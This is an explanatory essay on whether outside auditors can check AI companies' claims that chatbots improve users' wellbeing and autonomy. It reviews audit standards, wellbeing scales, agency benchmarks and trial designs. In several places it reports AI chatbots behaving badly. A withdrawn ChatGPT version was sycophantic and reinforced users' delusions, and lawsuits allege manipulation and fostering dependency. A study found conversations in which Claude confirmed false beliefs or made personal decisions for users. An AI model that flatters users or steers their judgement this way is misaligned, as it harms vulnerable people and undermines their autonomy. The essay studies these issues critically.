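# Can third-party audits verify claims that AI products improve user wellbeing?

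## What do AI companies claim about wellbeing, and what is an audit?

A wellbeing claim is a company's public statement that its product makes users' lives better. Makers of chatbots, AI companions and wellness apps claim on their blogs, in app stores and in press releases that users feel less lonely, cope better with stress, or gain more control over their lives. Claims about control concern autonomy, which here means a person's capacity to form and act on their own judgement, including about whether to keep using the product. A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body that is neither the company nor its customer. Outside auditors routinely examine company accounts and factory procedures. Whether they could also confirm that a chatbot leaves people better off depends on what they can measure, what they have access to, and what they are free to publish.

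### What the companies write

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that people use for homework, office work and personal troubles. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it builds the product "to help you thrive in all the ways you want". It said it had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for difficult conversations. It also said that when a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the user think the question through without answering it, an approach OpenAI sums up as "guiding—not deciding".

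Replika is a companion chatbot, an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its chief executive, Klochko (2026), makes a stronger claim than OpenAI in *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*: "People become more social, more confident, more themselves." Klochko attributes this to years of research at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, but both passages quoted from published studies are remarks by individual users.

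Some wellness app companies publish figures on user outcomes. Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, reports in its App Store listing that 91% of users who talk to the app a few times a week or more "made progress or met goals they set for themselves", and that these users have, on average, about one more meaningful real-world relationship. A footnote attributes the figures to "an ongoing research study". The company gives no comparator, such as a figure for similar people who used something else or nothing. The 91% figure also leaves out people who tried Ash and stopped using it.

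### Process, behaviour and outcome

One sentence in the App Store listing for Flourish, another wellness app, begins "Trained by psychologists", then describes how Sunnie, the app's AI companion, "listens, asks thoughtful questions" and offers coping tools, and ends with users who manage their emotions and "build lasting habits".

The opening words are a process claim, about what the company did. An auditor could settle it by reading contracts and training records and asking the psychologists what "trained" meant, such as whether they wrote the chatbot's instructions, graded its answers, or attended one meeting. The middle of the sentence is a behaviour claim, about what the product does. To check it, the auditor needs a scoring guide for what counts as a thoughtful question, and either a large sample of real conversations or the product's answers to a set of test messages. The end is an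 outcome claim, that users are better off because of the product. An auditor can't determine from training records or conversation scores whether anybody's habits lasted, so somebody has to measure the users themselves, probably more than once, and compare them with people who did not have the app.

OpenAI's post makes the same three kinds of claim. Its statement about the 90 physicians is a process claim, "guiding—not deciding" is a behaviour claim, and its statement about thriving is an outcome claim.

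Companies often print the three side by side, and readers who trust one can easily come to trust the next. In a press release of May 2026, Flourish Science, the company behind the app, announced that its clinician-designed safety layer had received the highest rating on a chatbot safety test called VERA-MH, and that randomised trials had found significant improvements in wellbeing. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the app, are the right sort of evidence for an outcome claim. The safety rating is not evidence for such a claim, because a chatbot could answer every distressed user safely without making any of them less unhappy.

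The wording of outcome claims can also make them hard to audit. Read strictly, "to help you thrive" states a purpose, so OpenAI could defend it without showing that any user thrived. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI wrote that more than 900 million people a week use ChatGPT "to improve their daily lives". An auditor could check the 900 million against the company's logs, but the statement includes no separate evidence that those people's lives improved. Flourish's listing makes a bolder claim, which is therefore easier to test. It describes the app as "shown to improve positive emotions, resilience, and stress levels", so an auditor can ask for the studies. Before an audit starts, the company has to commit to a version of its claim that could turn out false.

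Claims about autonomy are even harder to verify. Replika's makers write in its app store listing that Replika "gently nudges you toward the life you actually want". An auditor could count the nudges, but would need some independent knowledge of what users want to establish that the nudges lead them there, and not merely where they are easy to lead. OpenAI's measures present a similar difficulty. The company writes that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, but also that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find it useful. People also return to products they would rather stop using, and a count of visits can't distinguish the two cases.

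### The parts of an audit

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), gives accountants general rules for examining claims about something other than past financial figures. It calls such an examination an assurance engagement. The engagement has four parts: a claim, the criteria, or benchmarks, against which the auditor judges it, the evidence the auditor gathers, and the auditor's opinion in a written report. Its purpose is to let people other than the company rely more on the claim.

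One modest claim in OpenAI's post is that users will see gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. An auditor and the company might agree on criteria such as "a reminder appears in at least 95% of sessions longer than an hour" (the numbers are invented). The auditor would then check session logs, run some trial sessions, and give an opinion on whether the reminders appeared as stated. There is no benchmark for "thrive", so an audit of that claim cannot begin until someone supplies one.

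The IAASB judges evidence by both its quantity and its quality, and plentiful evidence can still be poor. Flourish's App Store listing has 910 ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 5. That is a fair amount of evidence, but it comes from people who chose to leave a rating, and hardly any of it bears on whether their lives changed. The IAASB also counts omissions as misstatements, so a company can publish an accurate number and still fail an audit. Even if Ash's 91% is accurate, an auditor could object that readers needed to know how the other users fared.

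In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the company or another party measures and the auditor checks the measurement. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures. For Ash, an attestation engagement would mean examining Slingshot AI's survey, including its questions and raw answers. A direct engagement would mean conducting a new survey of Ash's users, which costs more and requires a way to reach them.

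Opinions also come in two strengths, called assurance levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the claim is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the claim is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to the people relying on it. The IAASB says limited assurance should raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", which is a low minimum. If a company advertises its wellbeing claim as "independently assured" without naming the level, readers can't tell how thoroughly the auditor checked the claim or how strong the opinion is.

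If an auditor cannot get enough evidence and even a qualified opinion (one with stated reservations) would not be adequate, the IAASB's rules require the auditor to decline to give a conclusion, or to resign where the law allows it. This requirement may be important for claims about how chatbots affect users.

### Who does the auditing

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself, for example if OpenAI's staff check whether OpenAI followed its own testing policy. In a second-party audit, the auditor is an outside body with a stake in the organisation, typically a customer. For example, a university might send its own specialists to inspect the company behind Flourish before offering it to students. Third-party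 audits include certification and the audits that laws and regulators require.

Expert advisers fall outside this scheme, although readers may take them for auditors. OpenAI has a Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of physicians, and both help it decide how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. The IAASB expressly separates this kind of consulting from assurance. The physicians' advice may have made the product much better, but OpenAI does not describe them as giving the public an opinion, against stated criteria, on whether its claims are true. Georgetown Law (2025) also found it unclear how independent these clinicians are and how much they can influence the company's actions.

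### Controls and results

An audit can examine controls or results. A health inspector who reads a restaurant's refrigerator log and asks the cooks how they store raw chicken is auditing controls, the routines meant to keep the food safe. A trading standards officer who weighs a one-kilogram bag of flour is auditing a result. Auditing controls doesn't establish the result, because a restaurant with a perfect log can still make somebody ill and a miller with disorganized paperwork can still sell full-weight bags.

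ISO's guidelines are about management systems, so an auditor who followed them would be checking an AI company's processes. The auditor could establish that the company has a policy on users in distress, that staff know the policy, and that someone tests each new model against it before release. These practices would make some kinds of failure less likely, and confirming them would support a claim about the company's processes, but it would not show that users are less lonely.

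The bag of flour is a closer match for a behaviour claim, because the auditor can test the product directly. An outcome claim is more like a miller's claim that people who eat the flour become healthier. The auditor has to study those people to check that claim, because weighing the flour can't verify it.

### Why the question became pressing

In August 2025, the month OpenAI published its post about thriving, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company over his death. Seven more suits followed in November, including one from the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old student in Texas. PolitiFact, citing court documents, reported that Shamblin started using ChatGPT for homework and later exchanged declarations of love with it before dying by suicide. By February 2026, a California court had grouped a number of the mental health cases into one proceeding.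 Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33 on December 1.

The states' lawsuits bear more directly on wellbeing claims. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, so the alleged wrong includes what the company said as well as what the product did. The states also allege that OpenAI works to manipulate users and build dependency, which is close to the opposite of an autonomy claim. They cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI,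 saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). In its February update, the company had asked the public to reserve judgement on the mental health cases, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

An AI product could benefit users in general, as companies claim, and still harm particular people, as the suits allege. With 900 million weekly users, a harm that affects one user in a million affects 900 people. A study of a few hundred users would almost certainly miss that harm, and could correctly report that the average user was doing better. An auditor could therefore confirm an outcome claim without disproving the allegations in these cases.

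The best-known call for proof came from Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and later left. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In a New York Times essay, republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next (DT Next's *Moral hazard*), Adler replied that Altman had offered little evidence and that users deserved more than the company's word. He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety matters. OpenAI had just released estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but it gave no earlier figures, so outsiders could not tell whether anything had improved.

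Part of Adler's complaint is about controls. In spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested the model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adler estimated that such a test would cost less than ten dollars in computing. An auditor of controls would have noticed that the test was missing.

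The quarterly reports would be a different kind of evidence, and weaker than they may sound, because they would contain the company's own figures on distress in conversations. The rate could fall because the product got better, because distressed users left, or because OpenAI changed how it counts. Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not described its counting method in detail and had warned that future figures might not be comparable with past ones. An outside evaluator with access to the method could at least rule out a change in counting as the explanation. Calls for independent evaluators rest largely on such doubts. California now has an audit law for companion chatbots.

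## Can wellbeing and autonomy be measured?

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to hedonism, a life is better the more pleasant experience and the less suffering it contains. According to the desire account, a life is better the more the person gets what they want, regardless of how they feel when they get it. According to the objective list account, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most lists include friendship, knowledge and health.

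The accounts give the same result in ordinary cases, since people tend to want friends and enjoy having them. The results can differ for a companion chatbot. Suppose a lonely widower of 60 starts talking to one for two hours every evening. A year later he is more cheerful, but he sees his two old friends about once a month instead of every week.

On the pleasure account, he is better off provided the evenings add more enjoyment than the missed visits took away. On the desire account, he has what he wanted if that was someone to talk to at night, but he is worse off if he mostly wanted to stay close to his friends, however cheerful he feels. He may also have wanted their company last year but no longer want it. Desire theorists disagree about whether the earlier wish still counts, and an auditor who surveys him today will learn only what he wants now. On the objective list account, his loss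 of some friendship counts against the product even if he doesn't mind it, though he might still be better off overall if his health has improved enough to make up for it.

A company could report that he is happier, a critic could reply that he is losing his friends, and both would be right.

### What the questionnaires cover

No single questionnaire captures all of this. These are the instruments an auditor is most likely to come across:

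| Instrument | Items and scores | Period | What people rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | 5 statements; 0–25, usually multiplied by 4 to give 0–100 | Last two weeks | Good mood, calm, energy, rest, interest |
| PANAS | 20 words; separate positive and negative scores, each 10–50 | Set by the researcher, from "right now" to "in general" | Feelings |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | 5 statements; 5–35 | None | Life as a whole |
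| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 20 items; 20–80 | None | Loneliness and isolation |
| PHQ-9 | 9 symptoms; 0–27 | Last two weeks | Depression |
| Experience sampling | Set by the researcher | The present moment, several times a day | Mood, activity, company |

The WHO-5 is the World Health Organization's index of mental wellbeing. People rate five statements, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed", from "at no time" to "all of the time". WHO (2024) suggests treating a score below 50 out of 100 as a sign of poor wellbeing and a reason to check for conditions such as depression. *Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations*, which covers 43 countries, classes the index as a measure of hedonic wellbeing, so it is closest to the pleasure account. The widower's score would probably go up, and it wouldn't show the missed visits because none of the statements mentions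 other people.

The PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule) measures different feelings from the WHO-5. Its positive words tend to describe energetic states, such as "enthusiastic" and "alert", and don't include "calm" or "happy". An app that mainly relaxed its users could therefore raise their WHO-5 scores without changing their positive PANAS scores.

Questionnaires about the last two weeks rely on memory. In experience sampling, researchers send prompts to people's phones several times a day, often for a week or more, asking how they feel right then, what they are doing and who is with them. The answers could show whether a user is cheerful all day or only while the app is open. Responding so often is a burden on participants, though, and people who ignore the prompts may differ from those who answer.

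The Satisfaction With Life Scale is nearer to the desire account, because people judge their lives by their own standards. One of its statements is "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". It takes about a minute to complete, according to the University of Illinois' *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*. The scale has no time frame, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Life Satisfaction*. Scores are fairly stable, and people's results four years apart correlate at about 0.54. The scale can pick up changes during therapy, but a few weeks with an app may not change how somebody sees their whole life.

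The PHQ-9 covers the nine symptoms that psychiatrists use to diagnose major depression. A score of 10 marks the start of moderate depression. The scale is useful for testing a claim that an app relieves depression, but much less useful for testing a claim that it helps healthy people flourish, because a person with no symptoms already has the best possible score.

Researchers often shorten the UCLA Loneliness Scale to three items, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) gave a version of it to 467 adults who talk to AI for social purposes, along with a questionnaire on "relatedness", the sense of being close to others and cared for. They sorted the users into five profiles, from people who treat the AI as a tool to people with an intimate bond with it. The profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness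 but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. A company that wanted an impressive result could publish only the relatedness figure. The relatedness questions were about how the AI affected people's feelings of closeness, so users who felt close to it were likely to score well.

Combining several measures into one total doesn't solve the problem. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform for chatbots with invented personalities. Its six wellbeing questions covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Users who came mainly for companionship scored lower, although the survey can't show whether the lower wellbeing or the companionship use came first. In such a total, the widower's better mood could offset his weaker friendships and leave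 his score unchanged.

### Reliability, validity and how much change matters

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results, both across its own items and when the same person answers again, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (2025) examined both in a representative sample of 2,515 people in Germany, whose average score was 16.9 out of 25. Internal consistency was 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, so people who scored high on one statement usually scored high on the others. As evidence of validity, WHO-5 scores correlated at −0.64 with symptoms of depression and at −0.54 with loneliness. However, the WHO-5 and the loneliness scale share only about 29% of their variation (0.54 squared), so an auditor can't infer one score from the other.

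A scale can also be valid for one group and misleading for another. Psychologists wrote the UCLA item about lacking companionship long before companion chatbots existed. A devoted Replika user who is thinking only of the app could honestly answer that they never lack companionship. An auditor should therefore also ask how often users see other people.

Even a reliable scale is noisy for individuals. Psychologists commonly estimate the smallest change in one person's score that measurement error is unlikely to explain as:

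1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores, and r is the reliability. In the German survey the SD was about 23 on the 100-point scale, which gives a minimum of roughly 14 points. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, cites 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. One user's gain of 10 points could therefore be noise. Averaging over hundreds of users cancels out most of the noise, so a company can be confident of an average gain of 2 points, even though hardly anyone would notice a change that small.

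Researchers have to ask people what changes they notice. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 patients of British general practices four times, two weeks apart. Each time, the patients filled in the PHQ-9 and reported whether they felt better, worse or the same. The researchers calculated the average fall in score among patients who felt better, how much it exceeded the fall among patients who felt the same, and the cut-off that best separated the groups. They estimated that patients notice a fall of about 2 points, or a 20% reduction for those with moderate symptoms.

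The cut-off worked badly for patients with mild symptoms. Only 35% of those who felt better had improved by more than the cut-off. This matters for wellness apps because many of their users presumably have mild symptoms or none.

*The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* explains that England's public therapy programme counts a PHQ-9 change as reliable only if it is at least 6 points, because a smaller change could be measurement error. A threshold also depends on the measure used to set it. For Rejoyn, an app for treating depression, *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* put a meaningful improvement on a depression scale at 8 points when the threshold was based on clinicians' ratings of severity, and at about 11 when it was based on the PHQ-9. A company that picks its threshold after seeing its results can usually find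 one that those results meet.

### Measuring autonomy

Most people can tell an interviewer whether they have felt cheerful lately, but they may not be able to tell whether they still form their own judgements.

The best-established questionnaires come from self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness. A widely used version has 24 statements, eight of them about autonomy, such as whether people feel choice and freedom in what they do. Sahandi and Banks took their relatedness questions from this scale but left out the autonomy ones. The scale measures whether people feel free, usually in their lives as a whole, and someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad plan may still feel entirely free.

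Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin have held, roughly, that a person is autonomous if they would stand by their motives after thinking about them. An auditor could show users a record of their past month with the product and ask whether they would choose to spend the time that way again. This is a better question than "are you satisfied?", but it has a similar weakness, since the product may have shaped the judgement users rely on to answer it.

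An auditor could also test whether users can stop using the product. Volunteers could try to give it up for a week, or state how much they intend to use it next month so that the auditor can compare their answers with the usage logs. A large gap between intended and actual use is fairly good evidence of a problem. Difficulty stopping is weaker evidence, because people also struggle without things that help them, such as glasses.

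Finally, dependence has behavioural signs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) grades conversations with the chatbot Claude for these signs. Habitual checking counts as mild reliance, distress when the AI is unavailable as moderate, and being unable to get through the day without it as severe. One group of severely reliant users asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first.

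None of these measures is as well established as the WHO-5 is for mood. The WHO-5 is available in more than 30 languages, according to *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015), a systematic review, and it has population norms and a recognised cut-off. Users can also check its scores against independent evidence, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis of depression. Clinicians don't diagnose a lack of autonomy, so researchers can check a new autonomy scale mostly against other questionnaires. It's also unclear which answers on an autonomy scale should count as better. More cheerfulness is nearly always better than less, but people don't gain autonomy by refusing all advice or lose it by following the advice of a doctor they trust.

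### Scoring chatbots for supporting agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the chatbot's side of the conversation instead. It defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action, and tests six chatbot behaviours that should support it. An AI model generated and filtered 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another AI model graded the answers of 25 chatbot models, starting each answer at ten points and deducting for faults.

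| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Scores differed widely between developers. Models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, while models from xAI, the maker of Grok, averaged 17.8%. Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on avoiding value manipulation. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, are no longer current, so the method now matters more than the ranking.

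The results depend heavily on the definitions. In the value manipulation tests, a simulated user holds an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and has to trade it off against something conventional, such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the money, though some people would call that sensible advice rather than manipulation. Under "maintain social boundaries", a model loses points if it agrees to be the user's companion. Replika would fail this test because it provides companionship, which is what its customers pay for.

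Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the AI grader's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32. The low agreement among people suggests there isn't much of a shared standard for the grader to match. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. Because its users are simulated, it also can't measure effects on anyone's autonomy.

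### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude models to screen and classify 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment": false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values.

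A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the study mainly measured the potential for distortion. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if the AI confirms a delusion. It has potential to distort their value judgements if they leave moral judgements to the AI, and to distort their actions if the AI writes the messages and makes the decisions in their personal life.

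The most common kind of severe potential was for reality distortion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those on software development. A low overall rate can therefore be partly due to the large number of people who use Claude to write code, so an auditor checking a wellbeing claim should ask for the rate in personal conversations.

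Evidence that the harm had happened was rarer. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because the classifier could only detect harm that showed up in the same conversation, and people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

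The rates are also approximate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). If a person rated a conversation mild and the classifier rated it moderate, the ratings would count as within one level, but the conversation would still add to the 8%.

The users' own ratings are the biggest problem for measuring autonomy by asking people if they are happy with a product. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. Approval was also above average where users had visibly come to believe something false, but below average where they had acted against their own values, probably because many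 of them had noticed and regretted it. Approval ratings seem to miss losses of autonomy that users haven't noticed, and asking users what they endorse on reflection could well miss them too.

### Is wellbeing too contested to audit?

One objection is that nobody can audit wellbeing, because philosophers disagree about what it is and different scales produce different results. On this view, an auditor who certifies that an app improves wellbeing is taking a side in an unresolved dispute and presenting it as a finding.

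To check a wellbeing claim, an auditor needs only a definition of wellbeing stated in advance. Accountants can audit a company's profit even though people disagree about what the company is worth, because accounting standards define how to calculate profit. Similarly, an auditor could check the claim that an app raises its users' average WHO-5 score by 5 points in eight weeks without deciding which theory of the good life is true. Governments already measure wellbeing in a similar way. The OECD recommends official survey questions about how people evaluate their lives, how they feel, and eudaimonia, roughly a sense of purpose and of living well.

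I think the reply succeeds, but only for the claim as defined.

If a company has an auditor check WHO-5 scores and then advertises "a better life", the audit does not cover the advertised claim. The company could also choose the scale on which it expects to do best.

The IAASB's rules offer some protection because they require criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A definition of wellbeing for a companion chatbot that ignored contact with other people would arguably be incomplete, and the auditor could refuse to audit against it. The widower's case suggests a minimum of four measures: mood, life satisfaction, loneliness and time spent with other people. If all four improve, the philosophical dispute hardly affects the verdict on that product. If some improve and others don't, the auditor can report each one separately and let readers decide how to weigh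 mood against time with other people.

An auditor can define autonomy in advance too, but will find it harder to set a pass mark. The auditor could turn OpenAI's "guiding—not deciding" into a limit on the share of relationship conversations in which ChatGPT decides for the user. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, which an auditor with access to ChatGPT conversations could use to measure that share. Nobody yet knows how low it has to be for users to keep their own judgement.

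## What evidence would show that a product causes an improvement?

Suppose a lonely widower's WHO-5 wellbeing score rises from 40 to 55 in the year after he starts talking to a companion chatbot. Grief tends to ease with time, and he may also have joined a choir or started taking an antidepressant. The chatbot improved his life only if he is better off than he would have been after the same year without it. Researchers call that year without the chatbot the counterfactual.

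Nobody can observe how a chatbot user would have felt without the chatbot, so an auditor has to estimate it from other people. The result is an average across many users, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped any particular user.

### Why before-and-after scores mislead

People's moods fluctuate, and people tend to look for help when they feel worse than usual. Whatever they try, their next wellbeing score will probably be closer to their own average, an effect called regression to the mean. Measurement error adds to this effect, because someone who scores very badly partly by chance will usually score better next time.

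Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, studied 8,744 patients of a Stockholm clinic that provides therapy over the internet. The patients filled in symptom questionnaires when they referred themselves and again just before treatment, typically about seven weeks later. Over that period, depression scores improved by 0.38 standard deviations and insomnia scores by 0.58. If the patients had started using an ineffective app on the day they referred themselves, a before-and-after comparison could have made it look as though the app caused all of this improvement.

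Waiting time accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement in depression, so natural fluctuation may not be the main cause. Patients may also overstate their symptoms when asking for help, or feel better once a clinician has listened to them. Any of these would inflate the improvement in a before-and-after comparison.

People often improve without the product in other settings too. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled 107 trials of digital treatments for depression and found that the control groups had improved by 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* reports that 54% of these young people recover within a year without specific treatment.

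*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial of the Flourish app in which students' loneliness fell both with and without the app, probably because they were making friends as the term went on. Before-and-after scores can also hide a benefit. In the same trial, scores on a broad wellbeing scale fell slightly without the app and held steady with it, so comparing app users' scores before and after would have shown no effect on that scale.

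### Five designs

A **randomised trial** assigns the product by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, even in ways nobody measured. If their wellbeing scores later differ by more than luck can explain, the difference is the effect of being given the product. This assumes that researchers can follow nearly everyone, and that one person's assignment doesn't affect another person's score. The researchers also have to count everyone they assigned, including people who barely opened the app, because diligent users differ from the rest in other ways. Only 43% of the students given Flourish used it at least twice a week throughout, and Cachia and colleagues rightly kept the others in the analysis.

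A trial that gives a chatbot to new users can't show how it affects people who have relied on it for years. Researchers can study those people by having them stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Only 1,250 of the 7,900 people they screened qualified. To qualify, people had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, and the most dependent users may well have refused.

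Random assignment also removes choice, which can affect the result. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better. A trial that includes people who wouldn't choose the product could therefore understate its benefit to customers, who did choose it. An auditor could avoid this by recruiting only people who want the app, then randomly assigning who gets it.

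A **holdout group** is a random share of ordinary users from whom the company withholds a product or feature. For example, OpenAI could withhold its break reminders from 1% of users, then survey users with and without them. The comparison would show the reminders' effect in everyday use, provided that the held-out users didn't get them some other way and that both groups answered the survey at similar rates. But both groups would still have ChatGPT, so even if a company showed this way that each of several features helps, it wouldn't know whether users would be better off without the product.

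In a **staggered release**, some places get the product before others. If average wellbeing rises by 3 points at universities that have an app and by 2 points at those still waiting, the estimated effect is 1 point. To attribute that point to the app, we have to assume that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This would be false if, for example, the company launched first where students were in crisis and likely to recover anyway. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and economists later used those dates to estimate its effect on students' mental health.

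With **randomised encouragement**, anyone may use the product, but researchers randomly choose who gets a nudge, such as a free subscription. Suppose the nudge raises the share of people using an app by 20 percentage points, and the encouraged group averages 0.04 standard deviations happier than the rest. Dividing 0.04 by 0.20 gives an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on the people who used the app because of the nudge. This estimate doesn't cover people who would have used it anyway. It also assumes that the nudge affects wellbeing only through use of the app, which would be false if getting something free made people happier. Some researchers would rank this design above staggered release because the nudge is assigned at random, but it needs very large samples.

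An **observational comparison** compares users with similar non-users, adjusting statistically for differences such as age, income and earlier mood. It identifies the product's effect only if the researchers have measured every important difference between the groups. Lonely people, for example, may be more likely to start using a companion chatbot. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared companion users with several control groups and found that a measure of their interactivity was 18% lower than in one group but 9% higher than in another.

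An auditor can't just discount observational results by a standard amount. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid some of their 35,442 participants to stop using one of the platforms for six weeks and others for one week. When they applied the usual observational methods to their data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

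### How many people a study needs

If each group has n people, the gap between the two averages has a random error of about √(2/n) standard deviations. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, which means the gap has to exceed 1.96 times that error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they need the true effect to be larger still, by another 0.84 times the error. Setting d equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) and rearranging gives:

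n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

| True effect (d) | WHO-5 points, if the standard deviation is 23 | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | about 6,300 |

A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Adjusting for starting scores reduces the number needed, by about half if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. Researchers need to recruit extra people to allow for dropout.

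The bottom row is realistic for a mass-market product. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041, compared with 0.27 for the average psychological intervention. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. An effect that small could still add up to a large total benefit across hundreds of millions of people.

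Small trials can also make products look harmless or useless when they aren't. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games and found no significant effect on loneliness. With about 78 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

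Randomised encouragement requires a much larger sample. In the free subscription example, the app improves wellbeing by 0.2 among the people who respond to the nudge, but they are only 20% of the group. The average difference between the groups is therefore 0.04, which takes about 9,800 people per group to detect. That is 25 times as many as in a trial where everyone assigned to the app uses it and nobody else does. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives the general rule, which is to divide the sample size by the square of the difference in take-up. OpenAI could quickly recruit the roughly 20,000 people needed, but a start-up might not have that many users.

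### The comparator

The size of the effect depends on what the comparison group gets. In the trials that Tong and colleagues pooled, people on waiting lists improved by 0.23 standard deviations within eight weeks, while people who got information, such as a pamphlet or website, improved by 0.53. If an app's users improved by 0.60, its effect would be 0.37 against the typical waiting list but only 0.07 against the typical information group. This comparison is rough because the groups come from different trials with different patients, but a company that wants a large effect has a good reason to choose a waiting list.

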